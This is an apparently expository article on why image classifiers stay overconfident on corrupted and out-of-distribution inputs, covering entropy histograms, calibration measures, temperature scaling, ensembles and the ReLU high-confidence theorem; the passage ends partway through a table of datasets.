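# Overconfidence of neural networks on corrupted and shifted inputs, and how it varies with model size

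## Confidence, entropy and the kinds of shifted input

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it has learned to recognise. On pictures like those in its training data, a high probability for the top class usually goes with a correct answer. On blurred, noisy or fogged pictures, the classifier often makes more errors while its top probabilities stay high. A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence, the probability it gives to the top class, is higher than its accuracy on the same inputs.

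Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on MNIST-C, a set of degraded versions of the same digits. One version of the network had a median confidence of 0.99 on fogged digits, even after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. A fogged 4 misclassified as a 9 can therefore get the same 0.99 confidence as a clean 4. Another version, trained differently, had a median confidence of 0.51 on the same fogged digits.

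The network was meant for devices with kilobytes of memory, often in remote places where nobody supplies correct labels. Without labels, an engineer cannot measure the error rate and has little to go on except the network's own probabilities. Ghanathe and Wilton's monitor averages the confidence of the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when the average drops below a threshold. Frost on the lens should lower the average and prompt someone to check the device, but the monitor raises no alarm if the average stays at 0.99. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues describe a similar problem for hospitals in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). If only low-confidence images go to a physician, confident errors go unreviewed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that uncertainty estimates matter most when inputs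 have drifted from the training data, because users then need to know when to stop trusting the output.

### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits count. Confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. Predictive entropy takes in all of them:

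H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has the same share. For ten classes, with whatever the top class leaves over spread evenly across the other nine, the numbers are these:

| Confidence | Lead of the top logit over the rest | Predictive entropy (nats) |
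|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The table assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. If a network instead puts 0.6 on "cat" and the remaining 0.4 on "dog", the entropy is only 0.67 nats, less than half the table's value at the same confidence. Entropy can therefore distinguish probability split between two classes from probability spread over ten, even when confidence is the same. The difference may be slight for monitoring. Ghanathe and Wilton tried entropy in their alarm, got similar results, and kept confidence because it needs no extra processing on a tiny chip.

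### Corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. The term covers cases in which the network should behave in opposite ways.

A corrupted input is a picture from a known class that noise, blur, weather or compression has degraded. A fogged 4 is still a 4, so some confidence may be justified. A network that reads 80% of fogged digits correctly should have an average confidence of about 0.8 on them, and an average of 0.1 would be underconfident. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, as the term is used here, belongs to none of the classes. If a digit classifier is given a picture of a sandal, all ten possible answers are wrong, so accuracy is zero by construction and no confidence is justified. However, softmax cannot output "none of these", and the largest of its ten probabilities can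 never fall below 0.1. The best available output is a uniform distribution, which has an entropy of 2.30 nats.

Ghanathe and Wilton test corrupted and OOD inputs separately. Their OOD inputs are clothing images for the digit network, photographs of house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), and recordings of other words for a speech network trained to recognise ten words. One of the methods they compare, G-ODIN, was designed to detect OOD inputs. It ranked first of seven at separating house numbers from correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On corrupted inputs it stayed overconfident, and most of the other methods did better. Success at detecting OOD inputs evidently does not carry over to corrupted inputs, so a result for one kind should not be assumed to hold for the other.

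### Calibration, and what each measure misses

A network is overconfident on corrupted images only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and entropy doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a network gives 0.99 on each of 1,000 fogged images, so the entropy is 0.08 on every one. If 990 of the answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If 600 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.39. An entropy histogram, which plots the number of inputs at each level of entropy, would be identical in the two cases because the entropy formula doesn't use the correct label. Ghanathe and Wilton call the median confidence of 0.99 on the fogged digits overconfident but report no accuracy for fog alone. The alarm's results across all the MNIST-C corruptions support their claim. The area under its precision-recall curve, where higher means fewer missed or false alarms, was 0.52 for the version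 that stayed at 0.99 on fog and 0.63 for the version that dropped to 0.51.

Calibration is the property that makes the comparison with accuracy exact. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a network is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so the usual estimate groups predictions into M bins by confidence and compares averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

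ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The absolute value hides the sign, so an ECE of 0.1 may mean overconfidence or its opposite. A network that outputs 0.7 for every input and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero, though its confidence cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one. Ghanathe and Wilton add that most predictions crowd into the top few bins, which then settle the score almost alone, and the binned estimate also carries a statistical bias that Minderer and colleagues examine.

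Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that each input's true class received:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(true class)

NLL is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. NLL and the Brier score are both lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but they penalise confident errors differently. If a network picks the wrong class out of ten and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine, raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 moves the Brier score for that input from 1.98 to 2.00, its maximum. The NLL rises from 6.8 to 11.4 and has no maximum. Ghanathe and Wilton prefer NLL because the Brier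 score barely changes at such high confidence, but a few extreme errors can dominate an average NLL. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a network can improve either one just by getting more answers right.

Brier scores from different papers should be checked before they are compared, because papers may define the score differently. Ghanathe and Wilton report 0.023 for a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83% of clean images correctly. Under the formula above, each wrong answer contributes at least 0.5, so a network that gets 17% of images wrong must score at least 0.085. The reported score is possible only if the sum is also divided by the ten classes.

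### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for a miscalibrated network. Guo and colleagues divide all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = max_k softmax(z / T)_k

Setting T above 1 flattens the probabilities and raises the entropy, while setting it below 1 sharpens them. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In the table above, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit lead of 6.79. With T = 2, the lead halves, the confidence falls to 0.77 and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 1.05 nats.

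Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled pictures the network did not train on. This search over a single number takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling assumes, however, that the held-out and test pictures come from the same distribution, and fog violates that assumption. The procedure fits T to clean pictures, which may need only mild softening, and then divides the logits of a fogged picture by the same T. If fog sharply lowers accuracy but leaves the top logit's lead intact, the correction is too small, and the procedure can't detect this. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, test a variant that adds unrelated texture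 photographs to the held-out set and labels each one with equal probability for every class, which pushes T upward. This improved calibration on shifted data but often worsened it on clean data, a trade-off that is hard to avoid when the same T applies to every input.

A network that is well calibrated on clean data may also be of little use for monitoring. One method in Ghanathe and Wilton's comparison averages a network's predictions over several passes, each with randomly chosen units switched off. On clean images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its accuracy was 0.34 and its median confidence was nearly equal, at 0.345. Corruption lowered the median confidence only to 0.27, too small a drop for the alarm to detect reliably.

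### The corruption benchmarks

Much of the evidence on corrupted images comes from test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. This makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one extra kind meant for tuning a method without using the test corruptions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Studies that use all 19 kinds, such as Ghanathe and Wilton's, have 95 corrupted copies.

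| Group | The 15 standard kinds | Extra kind |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

An algorithm generates every corruption, and some, such as fog, vary from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on these corruptions, because testing a network on corruptions it has already seen shows little about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

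Severity levels can be compared within one kind of corruption but not across kinds. Fog at a given level tends to hide an object more than a brightness change does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, on the same corruption. They describe the range of severities as "negligible to pulverizing". At the highest severity the label is still nominally correct, but the picture may contain little evidence for it, and the distinction between corrupted and OOD inputs becomes less clear. Results also depend on whether severities are pooled. Ghanathe and Wilton draw equally from all five severities for each kind of corruption, whereas Minderer and colleagues track calibration from one severity to the next, so a network that performs well until level 3 and then fails can look quite different in the two analyses.

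*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. MNIST-C includes shifted and rotated digits, but at only one severity. More importantly, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions do not always hold for natural shifts, and they test on changes of hospital scanner, tissue stain and camera location instead.

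### Three views on size

Researchers disagree about whether a network's size affects its overconfidence on corrupted and shifted inputs. Ghanathe and Wilton argue that small networks are less overconfident than large ones on corrupted images. Minderer and colleagues find that larger networks keep their calibration better as the shift grows, even though they are often slightly worse calibrated on clean images. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that pretraining on large general datasets and the choice of training and calibration method matter more than the number of parameters.

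## How entropy histograms of clean and corrupted test sets are made and read

These views on model size differ on how much a network's certainty falls when images are corrupted. An entropy histogram shows this drop. An experimenter computes the entropy of the network's prediction for each image in the clean test set and for each corrupted copy, then plots both sets of values on one axis. The method requires no labels or retraining and works on any classifier that outputs probabilities.

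### Making the plot

The experimenter starts with a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) treats the 10,000 clean test pictures of CIFAR-10 as severity 0. Each of the 19 corruptions supplies another 10,000 pictures at each of five severities, so a full run takes 960,000 predictions. Networks usually expect pixels rescaled by the mean and spread of the training pictures, and the protocol uses those same two values for every set. If the experimenter recalculated them on fogged pictures, the rescaling would restore some of the contrast that the fog removed, and the plot would mix the effect of the fog with the effect of the new preprocessing.

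Each picture yields one entropy value, so the clean set and each of the 95 corrupted sets yield 10,000 values apiece. The two histograms on a plot should use the same bins, and if the sets differ in size, the vertical axis should show proportions instead of counts. A good classifier has very low entropy on most clean pictures, so the first bin can be much taller than the others. Narrower bins near zero, or a logarithmic scale, keep the tail visible.

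An overconfident network's entropies cluster near zero on both clean and fogged images, so the two histograms almost coincide. This indicates overconfidence only if accuracy has fallen. If a network becomes less confident on fogged images, its clean entropies stay near zero while its fogged entropies spread to the right, some of them close to log K. Ideally, according to Ovadia and colleagues, entropy rises as accuracy falls. At severity 1, a network may still classify nearly every image correctly, so the two histograms should almost coincide even for a network that meets this ideal.

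### Thresholds and AUROC

To flag doubtful inputs, the experimenter chooses an entropy threshold from the clean test set alone, often the 95th percentile, and flags any input above it. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of clean pictures are flagged, so 5% is the baseline for corrupted pictures. If 6% of foggy pictures are flagged, fog has hardly increased the share of high-entropy predictions.

A small example shows the arithmetic. All its numbers are invented. Two ten-class networks, A and B, have the same entropies, in nats, on 20 clean pictures:

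0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80, 1.40

On five fogged pictures, network A has entropies of 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.60, and network B has 0.45, 0.90, 1.30, 1.60 and 1.90. A threshold of 0.80 leaves one clean picture in 20 above it. The coarse histograms look like this:

| Entropy (nats) | Clean, both networks | Fogged, network A | Fogged, network B |
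|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.80 (flagged) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Network B flags four of the five fogged pictures and network A flags none.

The flag rate depends on the threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not, because it covers every threshold at once. The experimenter slides the threshold from the highest entropy down to the lowest, plots the share of corrupted pictures flagged against the share of clean pictures flagged, and measures the area under the resulting curve. That area equals the chance that a randomly drawn corrupted picture has a higher entropy than a randomly drawn clean one, with ties counting half:

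AUROC = P(H_corrupted > H_clean) + ½ P(H_corrupted = H_clean)

When the AUROC is 1, the histograms do not overlap. The example has 20 clean pictures and 5 fogged ones, which form 100 pairs. Network A's five fogged entropies exceed 11, 12, 13, 15 and 18 of the clean ones. The fogged picture therefore has the higher entropy in 69 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.69. For network B the counts are 17, 19, 19, 20 and 20, which add up to 95 pairs and an AUROC of 0.95.

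Network A's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance even though the network flags nothing. Fog raises its entropies, but only within the range that clean pictures already cover, and the AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice because they would flag half the clean set. Real tests produce similar values. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, measured how well the entropy of one ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 separates clean pictures from shifted ones. The AUROC was 0.948 for clothing images and 0.857 for CIFAR-100, whose classes were not in the training data. It averaged 0.686 over 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. That average includes mild corruptions that leave a picture easy to recognize, so some of the gap is not a fault in the network.

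Reporting the flag rate next to the AUROC guards against this, and plotting the flag rate over all thresholds is better still. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun and colleagues, 2023) includes such a plot for probabilistic circuits, which compute exact probabilities through sums and products. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the house-number pictures on which the circuit had trained, it flagged only 24% of pictures from LSUN, an unrelated collection of scenes, although many researchers had assumed that such models were robust to unfamiliar data.

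Papers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, instead of clean pictures from corrupted ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports an AUROC of this kind for entropy, 0.837, pooling 14 networks over all of CIFAR-10-C. This figure is not comparable with the 0.686 of Chau and colleagues, because detecting a network's errors is a different task from detecting corrupted inputs.

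### Deep ensembles and unknown classes

The histogram became a standard diagnostic through work on ensembles. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained M networks of the same design on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities, p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m.

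Averaging raises entropy exactly where the members disagree. If two ten-class networks each have a confidence of 0.99 but in different classes, each has an entropy of 0.08 nats, while their average has 0.76. If they agree, the average keeps the 0.08. In general,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one member's probabilities lie from the average. It is never negative, so an ensemble's entropy is at least the mean entropy of its members. On familiar pictures the KL term should be small, and on unfamiliar ones there is a chance that it will be large.

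Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted entropy histograms for known and unknown classes as they increased M, the number of networks in the ensemble. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST digits and tested them on digits and on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format. A second experiment used house numbers as the known classes and CIFAR-10 objects as the unknown ones, and a third divided ImageNet into dogs and everything else. For comparison, they ran Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes of one network with random units switched off.

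Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's histogram shifted toward higher entropy much faster as M increased, whereas dropout kept a peak near zero, so it still labeled some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble was weakest on the letter I, which looks like a 1 and on which its members agreed most. Larger ensembles also did better on ordinary test images. On ImageNet, going from one network to ten cut the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.96 to 0.79, and five networks were enough for most of that gain.

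All three experiments use inputs from unknown classes, and none of them tests corrupted pictures.

### Rising severity

Ovadia and colleagues ran that test in 2019. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They drew a box plot for each severity, with the box spanning the middle half of the 16 corruptions and the whiskers reaching the best and worst. The plots show both the trend across severities and how much the kinds of corruption differ. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, whatever the method. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error over all 80 corrupted sets.

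| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the last three methods have nearly the same median, but the ensemble has a clearly better upper quartile, which reflects the harsher corruptions.

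An ensemble of ten networks has ten times the parameters of one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, which roughly quadruples the parameters. At medium and high severity, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the narrow ones. This is early evidence that size does not greatly improve calibration, although it covers only one architecture and one increase in width.

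Ovadia and colleagues plotted entropy histograms for inputs from classes the networks had not learned. One set came from CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers. Another came from a text classifier trained on ten newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others, as well as on sentences from an unrelated corpus. Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences, less on the unfamiliar newsgroups and the least on the familiar ones. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups. For corrupted pictures, the team instead plotted a similar graph, the number of blurred pictures whose confidence exceeds each possible value. The ranking of methods also depended on the data. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution over each weight, did best on shifted MNIST digits, but ensembles did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a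 result from digits alone deserves some caution.

Later work has mostly kept the finding about ensembles and looked for ways to get the same effect with less compute. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the calibration error of a single pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-C rose from 4% to 10% with corruption severity. The error stayed at about 1 to 2% for both a deep ensemble and an implicit ensemble, which gets several predictions from one network. The implicit ensemble's advantage was smaller on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

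The use of entropy has changed more. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) draws predictive entropy as a curve over the corruption levels of CIFAR-10-C, one curve for each of two training methods, which is easier to read than ten overlapping histograms. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replaced the visual comparison with a running test. Their method stores the entropies of n clean pictures and finds the rank of each new entropy among them. If nothing has changed, the chance that the t-th new picture takes rank j is

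(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j counts the earlier new pictures that had the same rank. The method places notional bets against these odds, learns from past ranks whether to back high or low ones, and raises an alarm when its stake has grown twentyfold. Without a shift, the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%.

With a public ResNet-20 and severity-5 corruptions, 20 stored clean pictures were enough to raise an alarm within 28 new pictures in 80% of trials. With 50 stored pictures, 20 new ones were enough. Entropy can therefore show quite quickly that a whole stream of pictures has changed, even when the histograms overlap too much to tell reliably whether a single picture is corrupted. Kuang and Xia also took their clean and corrupted pictures from separate parts of the test set, a precaution worth copying because a fogged picture and its clean original are not independent observations.

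### Misreadings

Comparing two networks' histograms on fogged pictures without their clean histograms can mislead, because some networks have higher entropy on everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that GoogLeNet has higher entropy than a network based on VGG16 even when its answer is right, and a smaller gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose one network's median entropy rises from 1.2 nats on clean pictures to 1.3 on fogged ones, while another's rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The first has higher entropy on fog but is far less sensitive to corruption, as measured by the rise from clean to fogged. The clean histograms are particularly important when comparing networks of different sizes, because a small network that struggles with its task may be unsure of clean pictures as well. Setting each network's threshold from its own clean entropies removes most of the problem.

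Temperature has a similar effect. Take a clean picture with logits (6, 2, 0) and a corrupted one with logits (4, 2, 0). Their entropies are 0.11 and 0.44 nats at temperature 1, and 0.52 and 0.83 at temperature 2. Both rise by about 0.4, and the gap between them shrinks slightly. A threshold of 0.3 separates the two pictures at temperature 1 but flags both at temperature 2, so each change of temperature requires a new threshold. Temperature affects the AUROC less. With two classes the AUROC cannot change, because temperature preserves the order of the entropies, but with more classes the order may change somewhat. In the study by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling gave the CIFAR-10 network higher entropy on house numbers than any other method did. It would rank first on that histogram alone, but it was less well calibrated than the ensemble on strongly corrupted pictures.

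Raw entropies from networks with different numbers of classes should not be plotted on the same axis, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of classes. It is 2.30 nats for ten classes, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand, so an entropy of 1 nat is 43% of the maximum on CIFAR-10 and 14% on ImageNet. Dividing by log K, where K is the number of classes, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks still differ, because a thousand classes include many near-duplicates, such as breeds of dog, that share probability even on clean pictures. Flag rates and AUROCs are easier to compare across datasets, since each compares a network with itself. Differences in the base of the logarithm can also mislead readers. Chau and colleagues compute entropy in bits, which makes the maximum for ten classes 3.32.

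Pooling all severities into one corrupted histogram hides how the network's uncertainty changes with severity. For example, a network that flags 6%, 8%, 15%, 40% and 81% of pictures at severities 1 to 5 has the same pooled rate, 30%, as a network that flags 30% at every severity. Only the first network flags more pictures as the corruption gets worse, while the second flags as many at the mildest severity as at the worst. Pooling over kinds of corruption also loses information. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* warns that its own pooled results hide differences between noise, blur and the other families. Plotting one histogram per severity, or a curve like OrthoGrad's, separately for each corruption family avoids both problems.

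Different histograms can still give an AUROC of 0.5. A corruption might make a network more certain about some pictures and less certain about others, and the two changes can cancel. Kuang and Xia show this with a normal distribution that widens around a fixed centre. A value drawn after the change has a one-half chance of exceeding one drawn before it, however wide the distribution gets. In their simulations, a test based only on the order of the values almost never detected such a change within 1,000 observations, whereas a test that scored distance from the middle of the clean values almost always did. Plotted histograms would show the difference, which is a good reason to publish them along with the AUROC.

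The word "entropy" sometimes refers to a different quantity. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports the entropy of the distribution of a network's answers over a whole test set, which reaches 4 bits when all 16 categories come up equally often. Lower values indicate a stronger bias towards particular categories. A network that labels every noisy picture a bottle has an answer entropy of zero, even if it gives "bottle" only slightly more probability than any other category and so has a high predictive entropy on each picture. A network can also have high answer entropy and low predictive entropy, if its answers are near-certain but spread evenly over the categories.

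An uncorrupted picture can also produce high entropy if it is ambiguous. A carelessly written 4 that could pass for a 9, for example, should get a split prediction. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an existing method that uses predictive entropy only for this kind of ambiguity and detects unfamiliar inputs from the network's internal features. The right-hand tail of a clean histogram may therefore consist largely of ambiguous pictures, which push up the 95th percentile used as the threshold.

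Published histograms seldom compare several sizes of one architecture. Jimenez and Katzfuss use a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, but that pair cannot isolate the effect of size because VGG-16 has more parameters and fewer layers, and it lacks shortcut connections. A study that isolated size would train one architecture at several widths, and separately at several depths, with the same data and training schedule. It would then plot each network's entropies on corrupted inputs at every severity against its own entropies on clean inputs.

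## What a network's output does far from its training data

Entropy histograms show how a network's certainty changes when its inputs change, but not why. The two best-known explanations seem to contradict each other. One is a theorem that a common kind of network becomes almost completely certain once the input is far enough from the training data. The other comes from experiments in which networks became less certain as their inputs became less like the training data, and their outputs moved towards a single answer that did not depend on the input.

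### The ReLU theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the theorem for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with average or max pooling.

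The proof starts from a single input x. Some units are on for this input and the others output zero. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, each ReLU only multiplies by one or by zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear map plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row per class, and a has one number per class. Inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and each region has its own V and a. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions.

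Now multiply x by a growing number α, so that the input travels outward along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a ray cannot leave one and later come back to it. With only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From that point V and a are fixed, and the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

z_k − z_j = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

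where v_k is the row of V for class k. The second term is constant, while the first grows in proportion to α. One class therefore ends up ahead of all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the softmax turns this margin into a confidence that tends to 1.

The argument fails if two rows of V are identical, because the gap between those two classes' outputs stops growing. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant. The argument also fails in the rare directions where the outputs of the two leading classes grow at exactly the same rate.

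Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Its confidence at distance d is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5d)), which is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, since with T = 2 the gap grows half as fast but confidence still reaches 0.993 at distance 20 instead of 10. A confidence threshold would not flag these inputs either, because the network is more confident on them than on ordinary ones.

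Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, instead become uncertain far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training point x_l. Far from the training data, these terms and therefore the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to hold to a given precision. They leave a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an open problem.

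The theorem does not cover networks with smooth units such as GELU, which transformers mostly use. GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a network of 64 GELU units to the curve x² between −3 and 3, and its output grew on both sides of that range. The 34 units with positive input weights drove the growth on the right, and the other 30 drove it on the left. In a further test of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, the outputs of 14 also grew in both directions.

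Layer normalisation matters more. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each input, which removes most of the information about the input's length. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width. They found that without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the expected output grows without bound, while a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set and input. Ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units behaved the same way when fitted to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the plain networks continued in a straight line, while those with a normalisation layer soon levelled off.

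These results are for regression with a squared loss, so applying them to classifiers takes some caution. A classifier with bounded logits could still be overconfident. With ten classes, if the top logit can exceed each of the others by up to 10, the confidence can reach 0.9996. The guarantee also depends on training by gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can minimise the training loss just as well but give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation.

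### Why bounded pixels limit the theorem

An image cannot be scaled far along such a ray because its pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. If the brightest pixel in an image is already white, multiplying the image by any factor above 1 pushes that pixel out of range.

Common corruptions hardly lengthen the input vector. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which cannot increase the vector's length, apart from effects at the edges, and usually reduces it. Noise adds a little length. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and if their root-mean-square value is 0.5, the vector has a length of 27.7. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the picture a distance of about 5.5, but almost at right angles to the original vector, so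 the length rises only to about 28.3, or by 2%. The growth in logits that the theorem describes would be negligible over such a distance.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, think low-dimensional illustrations have misled people. Papers often illustrate overconfidence with points on a plane, where the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point outward. A network with two input values also has little to extract, so its last layer is a simple transformation of the input. In a deep image classifier, the last layer responds to combinations of shapes and textures that an unfamiliar picture may not contain. Pearce and colleagues also question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as out-of-distribution.

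Bounded inputs can still produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images, then searched near those images for the changes that raised confidence most. The networks were again highly confident on some of the altered images, which had no visible resemblance to the training classes. Including such worst cases in training reduced the problem. These changes were chosen to raise the network's confidence, unlike those caused by fog or a dirty lens. The theorem and these experiments establish that near-certainty on unfamiliar inputs is possible, but they do not explain why a network would give a fogged 4 a confidence of 0.99.

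### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied inputs that are unfamiliar but still within the normal range. They compared each network's predictions with the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

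With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction assigns 0.1 to each and has the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. It is more confident when the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the constant prediction is "healthy" with a confidence of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. A network whose output moved towards this prediction would have fairly high confidence even on a scan it could not classify reliably.

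Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, counting the two from the BREEDS collection separately.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | artistic renditions, sketches | ResNet-50 |
| OfficeHome product pictures | photographs, clip art, art | ResNet-50 |
| BREEDS, living and non-living things | new subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
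| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Skin lesions | patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled by age | Gaussian blur | VGG-style network |

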